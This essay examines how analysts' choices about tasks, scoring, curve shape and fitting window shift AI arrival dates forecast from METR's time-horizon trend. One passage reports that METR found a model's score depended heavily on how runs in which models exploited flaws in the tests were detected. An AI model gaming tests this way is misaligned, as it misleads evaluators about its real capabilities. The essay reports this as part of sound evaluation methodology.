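# Researcher Degrees of Freedom and Spurious Convergence in AI Timeline Forecasts

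## How does a trend line become an arrival date, and where do the analyst's choices enter?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as the ability to carry out a month of skilled software work unaided. Some forecasters survey experts, and some reason from the computing power that training will require. Many now fit a curve to a measure of past progress and extend it until it reaches the milestone. The finish line is the value of the measure that represents the milestone, and the arrival date is the date the curve reaches that value. The best-known chart of such a trend comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development.

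Reading a date off a curve takes one line of arithmetic, but the analyst must first decide which data to include, where the trend starts, what shape it has and what counts as arrival. Most of these decisions have several defensible options, and choosing a different one can move the date by years. They are examples of researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices an analyst can make in collecting, analysing and reporting data, each of which may change the result. The term comes from a paper on experimental psychology.

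### Flexible analysis in psychology

Psychologists usually judge a result by its p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no real effect. By convention a value below 0.05 counts as a finding, so a researcher who studies pure noise should report a false positive about one time in twenty. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that the real rate can be far higher. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers, laid out as experiments with 20 observations per condition. When a researcher could choose between two correlated outcome measures, or their average, 9.5% of the samples produced a "significant" effect. The rate was 7.7% when the researcher could add ten observations per condition after the first test failed, 11.7% when they could control for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. With all four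 options combined, it was 60.7%.

They also ran a real experiment on 20 undergraduates and used the same methods to conclude, with p = 0.040, that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger.

Simmons and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about the right choice combined with the wish for a significant result, not to dishonesty. In roughly 30 journal articles, they found that researchers had set cut-offs for suspiciously short reaction times at 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others. None of these is necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify any of them.

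Running only one analysis doesn't stop the data from influencing a researcher's choices, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Researchers can preregister, which means publicly recording their analysis plan before seeing the data, or they can go fishing, which means trying many analyses and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken think that most people do neither. They run a single analysis, but different data would have made a different analysis seem the natural choice. These data-dependent choices are the forking paths, and they don't require any intent to mislead. Gelman and Loken even regret the spread of the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom", because people who know they tried only one analysis may conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them.

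In one of their cases, researchers had to choose which days to count, much as anyone who fits a trend to AI progress must choose which dates to count. Two papers in the same psychology journal in the same year compared women at the fertile point of the menstrual cycle with women at other points. One compared days 6–14 with all other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Both found significant effects, and either team could have defended the other's window if its own data had pointed that way.

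### Five steps from test results to a date

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's original paper, documents the decisions behind its forecast in unusual detail, so the forecast is a good one to examine.

The analyst first chooses tasks and models. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. They tested 12 models that were among the most capable at their release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025.

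Next comes a score for each model. METR's score is the time horizon: the human working time of tasks that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, the team timed people on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's human time, with researchers' estimates where timings were missing. It then fitted a success curve for each model:

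probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so the model should complete a task half the time when t equals h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another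 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The third decision is the fitting window, the range of release dates the analyst includes in the fit. Kwa and colleagues used all their data, from 2019 to 2025. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days for the horizon, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

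Release dates are used only at this second stage. The success curves do not make later models score higher, which is why Nguyen and Fithian, who propose different curves, do not dispute the exponential growth.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis is already a choice of functional form, the mathematical shape that the analyst assumes for the trend. There are three main candidates:

- Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A horizon that starts at H and doubles every D days reaches H × 2^(n/D) after n days.
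- Superexponential growth has a doubling time that itself shrinks. If each doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first, and the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic curves also do this.
- S-shaped growth looks exponential early on, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling lies below the finish line, there is no arrival date at all.

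Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve, though they acknowledge that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks very similar. They also note that an AI able to do every task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so a trend that reached such a system would have to grow faster than exponentially.

Last, the analyst chooses which point on the trend counts as arrival. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, which they counted as 167 working hours. They argued that a new employee begins to be useful after about that long.

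A specification is one complete set of these choices, and it yields one arrival date. If each of the five steps has three defensible options, there are 3^5 = 243 specifications, and readers usually see one or a handful of them.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "involved many somewhat arbitrary choices", and they tested how much some of these affected the result. Their appendix also describes what looks like a forking path. In exploratory work, the team measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on only the longer tasks. The error bars were very wide, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time about half as long as the full set, so the team judged that no extrapolation would be robust. It then wrote 66 very short tasks to score older, weaker models, which extended the trend back to 2019. The task writers did not see how AI models performed on these tasks, and lengthening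 the series is a reasonable response to an unstable fit. But the team lengthened it after seeing that the shorter series gave an unstable result. If the 2024 models had matched the earlier trend, the team might have considered two years of data enough, without noticing that this was a choice.

Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement error is small. The growth in time horizons is certainly large, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, and no choice of window or weighting will erase that growth. The arrival date is more fragile than the fact of growth because it lies outside the data, it rests on a dozen models, and a small error in the slope adds up over every doubling still to come.

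### The arrival-date formula

For an exponential trend, the date follows from four numbers:

arrival date = start date + doubling time × log₂(finish line / current horizon)

The number of doublings that remain is the base-2 logarithm of the finish line divided by the current time horizon. Kwa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI's o1, whose time horizon they put at 39 minutes. The finish line of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, which is about 257 times as long, or almost exactly 2^8. Eight doublings at 218 days each, the figure they use for this example, take about 4.8 years. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the arrival date falls in September 2029. With the paper's headline doubling time of 207 days, the date would be about three months earlier.

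If the true doubling time is twice as long, the delay applies to all eight doublings, and the date slips by another 4.8 years. If instead o1's true horizon is half of 39 minutes, the trend needs one extra doubling, and the date slips by only 0.6 years.

The same holds for errors of any size. Let N be the number of doublings remaining and D the estimated doubling time. If the true doubling time is k times the estimate, the date moves by (k − 1) × N × D. If the true horizon is smaller than the estimate by the same factor k, the date moves by log₂(k) × D. The effect of an error in slope therefore grows with the number of doublings remaining, while the effect of an error in level does not depend on it.

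Many measurement errors shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If METR's contractors worked at half the speed of ordinary engineers, every human time would be twice as long as it should be, and so would every model's horizon. On a logarithmic axis, this would raise all the points by the same amount and leave the slope unchanged. An error changes the slope only if it differs between short and long tasks, or between old and new models. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single model's horizon because an easy sample of tasks raises the estimates for all models together.

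A later reanalysis supports them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, replaced METR's fixed human times with uncertain ones and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the o1 example, a 10% change in doubling time moves the arrival date by about half a year, and a factor of 2.3 in level moves it by about 0.7 years. So the date is far more sensitive to the slope than to the level, but this source of error makes the level uncertain enough to matter slightly more. The check varied only the human times, and for lack of data it did not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could tilt the trend.

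The analyst must also choose whether the formula's "current horizon" is the newest model's own score or the value on the fitted line. In the 2025 data, o3 lay clearly above the line. Starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days gives an arrival date at the end of 2028, while the central estimate from the fitted trend was mid-2029.

The slope also matters less relative to the level as the trend nears the threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evaluations in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update found that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, only about two doublings remain before the 167-hour threshold.

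| Starting point | Doublings left | Wait | Wait if the doubling time is twice as long | Wait if the current horizon is half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1: 39 minutes, doubling every 218 days | 8.0 | 4.8 years | 9.6 years | 5.4 years |
| Late 2026: about 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.1 | 7 months | 15 months | 11 months |

Starting from o1, doubling the doubling time delayed the forecast arrival date eight times as much as halving the starting horizon did, but starting from the late-2026 figures, it delays the date only twice as much. Long horizons are also the hardest to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite at the time gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

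Level errors can also be much larger than a factor of two. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. If the internal figures are the right ones, the trend has just over five more doublings to go, which would take about three years at o1's pace or about a year and a half at the late-2026 pace. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the extrapolations imply. If so, over a long enough distance the lower slope would delay the date more than the level error would.

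### A date has no threshold to cross

This arithmetic has no equivalent of the 0.05 threshold in a significance test. With that threshold, a psychologist trying different analyses knows what result to aim for and when to stop, and Simmons and colleagues could calculate how often pure noise would pass. A forecaster has no null hypothesis from which to derive the date expected if nothing were going on, so there is no false-positive rate to inflate. The natural measure of flexibility is instead the spread of arrival dates, in years, across the defensible specifications.

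A confidence interval does not supply that spread, because it describes the noise within one specification. METR computes its interval for the doubling time by resampling its tasks and runs 10,000 times. In the o1 example, the two ends of that interval correspond to waits of 3.6 and 5.3 years. An analyst who used an equally honest procedure but a different fitting window would get a different interval around a different centre.

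Forecasters also face a different temptation from psychologists. Simmons and colleagues cite a large literature on how good people are at reaching justifiable conclusions that suit them. In psychology that conclusion is nearly always a significant effect, but in forecasting it varies with the forecaster. A striking date attracts attention, and a sceptic can want a late date as much as an enthusiast wants an early one. The more common pull is probably towards a date that looks plausible. An analyst whose curve gives next March, or 2140, looks for a mistake, but may stop looking when the curve gives a year that respected colleagues have already named. The evidence from psychology concerns significance tests and applies to forecasting only by analogy, so the strength of this pull is conjecture. If it is strong, published arrival dates should lie closer together than the dates that the full range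 of defensible specifications would give.

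## How much do the chosen tasks and the scoring of each model matter?

Kwa and colleagues tested METR's choice of tasks by repeating the analysis on tasks that someone else chose. They used SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability made up of real problems from large open-source projects. The time horizon again grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Eight doublings take 1.5 years at the faster rate and 3.1 years at the slower one.

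The way the human times were obtained may account for some of the gap. METR timed contractors on most of its own tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues compared these estimates with contractors' actual times and found that the estimates were too low, especially for the easiest tasks.

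This kind of error steepens the trend. Suppose a weak model can just complete tasks that take a contractor 20 minutes, and a year later a stronger model can complete 80-minute tasks. The horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. If the annotators rate the easy tasks at 5 minutes and the harder ones correctly at 80, the horizon appears to have doubled four times, and the estimated doubling time falls to three months.

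Kwa and colleagues offer the annotators' bias only as a possible explanation, and it is unclear whether it explains the whole gap. Over one year, a 70-day doubling time produces about 2.7 more doublings than a 143-day one. To create that difference, the annotators' error would have to be about six times as large for the easiest tasks as for the hardest.

So the second exponential trend is weaker confirmation than it looks. It supports the claim that horizons grew roughly exponentially, but not METR's rate, which the arrival date depends on. The test was also easy to pass, because a doubling time near 143 days would have counted as a match, and a doubling time half that long did count, with an explanation for the difference.

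Kwa and colleagues also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of METR's internal coding tasks. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better. If an analyst measured horizons in maintainers' hours and the same ratio held at every task length, all horizons would shrink by that factor. At 207 days per doubling, the arrival date would be 1.3 to 2.4 years later, but the slope would not change.

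Messier tasks seem to have a similar effect. The team rated the messiness of its longer tasks using 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both.

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and changed the software that runs the tests. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days under the old version to 131 under the new one. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results file and runs to April 2026, gives about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over all years.

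The horizon of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The projected wait from that model to a 167-hour horizon falls from 2.3 to 1.8 years, mostly because of the steeper slope. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the new rate implies about one and a half more doublings than the old one. Opus 4.5's gain is only about a seventh of a doubling, so most of the steepening must have come from changes to other models' scores. METR changed the tasks and the test software together, so comparing the two doubling times is not enough to tell which change mattered more.

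### One model, several time horizons

Even when the tasks are fixed, a model's score depends on the statistical analysis. Alexander Barry (2026) examined this in a research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Most of the examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon, about 12 hours.

The note followed a correction to METR's fitting procedure, which until 3 March 2026 included a penalty on steep success curves (regularisation). Barry describes this as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve has to fit high success rates on shorter tasks, and a shallower curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length. The effect is reversed for weak models. The mistake therefore raised the newest horizons and lowered the oldest, which made growth look slightly faster.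 Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

Kwa and colleagues checked this setting in 2025 and found that the trend was not sensitive to it. But they only varied the strength of the penalty and did not try removing it. The models of that time were also further from being able to complete the hardest tasks in the suite, where the penalty distorts the results most.

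METR models the relation between task length and success with a logistic curve, which causes a related problem. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises a failure ten times as heavily where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success as where it gives 50%. Failures on short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The change could only improve its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

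Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for more failures on easy tasks, one capped the chance of success at 99.5%, and some, such as a simple rolling average, assumed no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and a factor of 2 at 80%. The results for most other models varied less.

METR's tasks come in families of similar problems. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family at a time, fitted the curve to a model's remaining results and predicted its success on the missing family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model, whereas METR's standard method estimates a separate steepness for each. Using the same steepness puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the standard fit. The test covers only the success curves and includes no later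 models, so it can't show whether the trend in horizons will continue.

Another worry is that developers might train on public tasks. The instructions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks. Leaving these out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had never solved.

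Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other problems of the same kind. Barry suspects the drop is mainly due to how much a few tasks can change a score.

The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, since overestimating a task makes it more likely to be in that group. This inflates the horizons of models that can do those tasks.

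To estimate the size of the effect, Barry added noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With the standard curve, this suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25–40% lower. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon the same and sometimes more than doubled it.

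Errors that affect only the newest models distort forecasts more than errors that affect all models equally. If they inflate the newest scores, an analyst who extends the fitted line uses a slope that is too steep, and one who starts from the newest model's own score starts too high. The table shows the second effect, with the doubling time held at 131 days.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Wait for a 167-hour horizon |
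|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 11 h 59 min | 16 months |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 19 months |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 19 months |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 20 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min | 21 months |

These choices move the date by about five months, roughly as much as the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 did. Barry concludes that most reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models but leave them within METR's confidence intervals, and that task selection matters more than the analysis.

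The first part of that conclusion is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals are very wide, often extending a factor of two in each direction. METR's original interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of three and a half doublings, and few defensible analyses would produce an estimate outside it. The intervals also allow for random error in both directions, which doesn't correct for biases that mostly push the estimate upwards.

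At least one correction raises the horizon estimates further. METR's human times count only successful attempts, leaving out people who struggled and gave up. Barry listed this among the problems that the note did not address. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%, enough to offset much of the reduction from correcting for noisy timings.

METR must also decide which runs count as successes. Its software and staff look for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the test, and human reviewers settle the final score. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

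### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026. They started from Barry's best-performing model, in which every AI has the same steepness, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

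Here α is the AI's ability, β is the shared steepness, and t is the time the task takes a human. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it never slopes downwards. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to Barry's.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted f to 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so on average a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

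Barry had also tried splines, without success, but had fitted a separate one for each AI. A single spline shared by all the AIs can be fitted to far more data. Nguyen and Fithian compared their models with Barry's on held-out task families, and theirs scored better under all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting they used. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, so changing the analysis can move an estimate outside the intervals after all. For the strongest AIs, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

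They also found that repeated attempts at one task add less information than attempts at the same number of different tasks. METR usually runs each AI on each task several times. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

None of this challenges the exponential pattern. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores α to fit on METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of ability even where the times themselves are inaccurate.

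An arrival date also requires the time, but METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the threshold is 167 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays straight between the two. If f has another flat region there, AIs could go from one-day to one-month horizons with little improvement in ability. If it is steep there, the horizon could grow slowly even while ability rises at its usual rate. A curve fitted to shorter tasks can't show which shape f has in that range.

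### Does the method build in the straight line?

The pseudonymous blogger shash42 (2025) argued in *How to game the METR plot* that METR's method almost guarantees its result. If task lengths are spread out on a logarithmic scale and a logistic curve converts results into horizons, each additional task a model solves is likely to extend the exponential trend. To support this, shash42 fitted curves with a fixed steepness using only each model's overall accuracy, without the results for individual tasks, and found the same trend.

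A simplified example explains why. METR's original tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. Suppose they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and that each model passes every task up to its horizon and fails every longer one. A model that passes a share s of the tasks then has this horizon:

horizon = 1 second × 2^(16.7 × s)

In the simplified formula, the horizon doubles with every 6 percentage points of accuracy. If accuracy rises by about 10.5 points a year, the doubling time is 207 days, METR's headline figure. A commenter on the post gave overall scores of 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Under the formula, that nine-point difference multiplies the horizon by 2.8, which is close to the factor of 2.6 between METR's original estimates for the two models.

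A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the logistic curve was not responsible, because replacing it with a deliberately crude alternative still gave exponential growth. Another commenter used a method that assumes no overall shape and got a similar trend with somewhat wider error bars. The METR employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on the tasks rising at a roughly steady rate.

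The reply answers the charge about the logistic curve but partly concedes the point about the tasks. The spacing of the tasks does turn steady gains in accuracy into exponential growth in hours. But METR's method can't make accuracy rise steadily over time. If scores had stalled for a year, the horizon would have stalled too, and if they had risen faster each year, the chart would have curved upwards. So the steady growth is a finding about AI models, while the doubling time also depends on how METR's tasks relate human time to difficulty.

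shash42's complaint about the number of tasks is harder to answer. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in the suite took people that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on around 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but on none between two and four. METR's curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. By shash42's count, the two-to-four-hour range held just six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training its models on such material for safety reasons.

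The descriptions of many tasks were also public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, deliberately or not. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper disagreed with parts of the post but agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. Other commenters pointed out that the long-run trend rests on six years of results, not 14 tasks. This supports the existence of the trend, but a forecast that uses only recent models relies heavily on those 14 tasks.

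### When models outgrow the tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

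Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data no longer determine where its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve, a few remaining failures, and human completion times, which are least certain for the longest tasks. METR issued its warning about readings above 16 hours when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A reading near that limit indicates that the model is very capable, but a forecast that starts from a 20-hour reading, when the true figure could as easily be 40, may be off by a factor of two from the start.

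A commenter on the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says the suite is really three sets of tasks. The commenter thinks models mastered the very short tasks by about GPT-4 and the middle set by about GPT-5, which left only RE-Bench with room for progress. If so, each part of the trend line reflects a different kind of work, and the newest part depends on a handful of research problems.

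Longer tasks are also hard to time, since fewer people can complete them and each attempt takes days. The same post suggests using AI judges, calibrated on tasks of known difficulty, to estimate task lengths without timing people. That would make adding tasks much easier, but the horizon would then depend on another model's estimates.

Other task suites have reached the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tests in which a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to the top of that suite, and the resulting time horizon estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour, a span of almost three doublings.

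Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for METR's November 2026 update. This addresses the shortage of difficult tasks. One new task required models to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful.

Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the update, or about 110 days, which is shorter than the previous 131 days. METR changed the tasks and added newer models, as it did in January, so the apparent further acceleration could reflect either change or both. An analyst would need to score the same models on both task suites to separate the two effects.

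## How much does the start date of the trend matter?

After choosing tasks and scores, an analyst must still decide how far back to start the trend. Kwa and colleagues report doubling times for several starting points. Going from o3's 110-minute time horizon in April 2025 to the 167-hour threshold takes about 6.5 doublings, so each doubling time gives a different date for reaching the threshold.

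| Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Arrival date, starting from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | all | 207 days | December 2028 |
| 2023–2025 | longer tasks only | 172 days | May 2028 |
| 2024 | all | 143 days | November 2027 |
| 2024 | longer tasks only | about 3 months | November 2026 |

The longest and shortest windows give dates two years apart. An earlier version of the paper gave a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models on all tasks, which would put the date at February 2027. A one-year window holds so few models that small changes to the data can move the date by months.

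All four dates start from o3's own score, which is itself a choice: METR's fitted line puts the first of them in mid-2029.

The earliest date has already passed, and the work-week horizon that Faisal reports for November 2026 is still two doublings short of a month. But the 207-day trend, extended from o3, would have reached only about 13 hours by then, more than one and a half doublings below the reported horizon. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

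### Extending the trend back to GPT-2

METR's response to this instability, the very short tasks that let it score GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, has a good statistical justification. The standard error of a fitted slope is

standard error = s / √(Σ(x − x̄)²)

where x is each model's release date, x̄ is the average date and s is the typical scatter around the line. If the same number of models covers six years instead of two, the standard error falls to a third.

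A six-year fit measures the average rate over six years, so using it as the current rate assumes that the rate has not changed. The 2024 models had just given the team a reason to doubt that assumption. With the same effort, the team could have scored more models from 2024. If those models had confirmed the three-month doubling time, the published date would have been much earlier.

The team checked the assumption by retrodiction. It fitted a line to the 2023–2025 models on the longer tasks and extended it backwards to see whether it matched the older models. In the earlier version of the paper, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model in this comparison, the doubling time was 191 days for the recent models and 212 days for the whole period, which the team called a close match. In the later version, which includes o3, the figures became 172 and 207 days. The team says in the appendix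 that the recent trend may be faster, though the difference is within the margin of error. Adding o3 probably caused much of the change in the figures, although the team also made other small changes between versions. Even within the margin of error, a difference of 35 days per doubling moves the forecast date by seven months.

METR also measured the oldest models differently. GPT-2 could not run in METR's agent software, so the team entered zeros for all the longer tasks, and GPT-3 scored zero on them. Both models' horizons therefore depend entirely on the short tasks. METR's own staff timed the short tasks with a web tool that left out the time needed to understand the context, whereas outside contractors did most of the longer tasks. If this made the recorded times for the short tasks too low, it lowered the oldest horizons and made the trend too steep.

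### Why the oldest models count most

In a straight-line fit, the models furthest from the average date have the most influence on the slope, which statisticians call leverage. Raising one model's value by one doubling changes the slope by (x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)² doublings per year, where x is a model's date in years and x̄ is the average date.

Suppose a fit uses twelve models, one each from 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023 and eight from mid-2024, which is roughly how METR's were spread. If the 2019 model's horizon were one second instead of two, a 207-day doubling time would fall by 11 days. Halving the horizon of one 2024 model would change it by only 3 days. Over 6.5 doublings, the 11-day change moves the arrival date by more than two months.

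A long window can also give a narrow confidence interval that excludes the recent rate. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fitted METR's 80%-success time horizons from February 2019 to November 2025 and got a doubling time of 6.8 months (95% interval 6.0 to 7.8). METR's doubling times for models since 2023 are shorter, at 5.4 months on its old tasks and 4.3 on Time Horizon 1.1. Those doubling times are for 50% success, but Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at both levels. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in a fit that starts in 2019, not the effect of choosing a different start date.

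For data on model size and training compute, O'Neill and colleagues analysed both the full history and the years since 2010. Their published table shows only fits that start in 2010, including a doubling time of 5.3 months for the training compute of frontier models, so readers can't tell from it how much the earlier start would have changed the rates. They chose the table's 12 measures from a database of 298, after discarding those with a poor exponential fit or a wide confidence interval, so the table can't show that AI measures in general grow exponentially.

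### Searching for a break

If the rate changed in 2024, a forecaster has a principled reason to start the window that year. Kwa and colleagues thought a change was possible but said they had too few models to rule out noise. They recommended a change-point test.

Such a test compares one straight line through all the data with two lines that meet or jump at a break date. Two lines always fit at least as well, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. For two separate lines and a break date fixed in advance, the usual statistic is

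F = ((R₁ − R₂) / 2) / (R₂ / (n − 4))

Here R₁ is the sum of squared errors from fitting one line, R₂ is the sum from fitting two, and n is the number of models. A large F is evidence of a break in the trend.

The p-value is valid if the analyst chose the date for a reason outside the data, such as the release of a new kind of model. Analysts more often try many dates and keep the one that fits best. With five unrelated dates and no real break, the chance that at least one passes the 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so trying a thousand of them inflates the false-positive rate far less than a thousand independent tests would, but it still inflates it. To correct for this, an analyst can simulate many data sets from a single straight line with realistic scatter, run the same search on each, and count how often the best break is at least as strong as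 the one found in the actual data.

The evidence that o3 lay above METR's long-run trend has a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues report p = 0.006, but if any of the 12 models would have been noticed for standing out this much, the probability of at least one doing so by chance is about 7%. Correcting for all 12 is probably too harsh, though, because the newest model is the natural one to check.

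### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most detailed search for a break uses a different measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

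The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Models with no benchmark in common can share a scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The formula does not use release dates, so the method does not assume any particular trend. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tries 5,000 dates for the break between the lines and keeps the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

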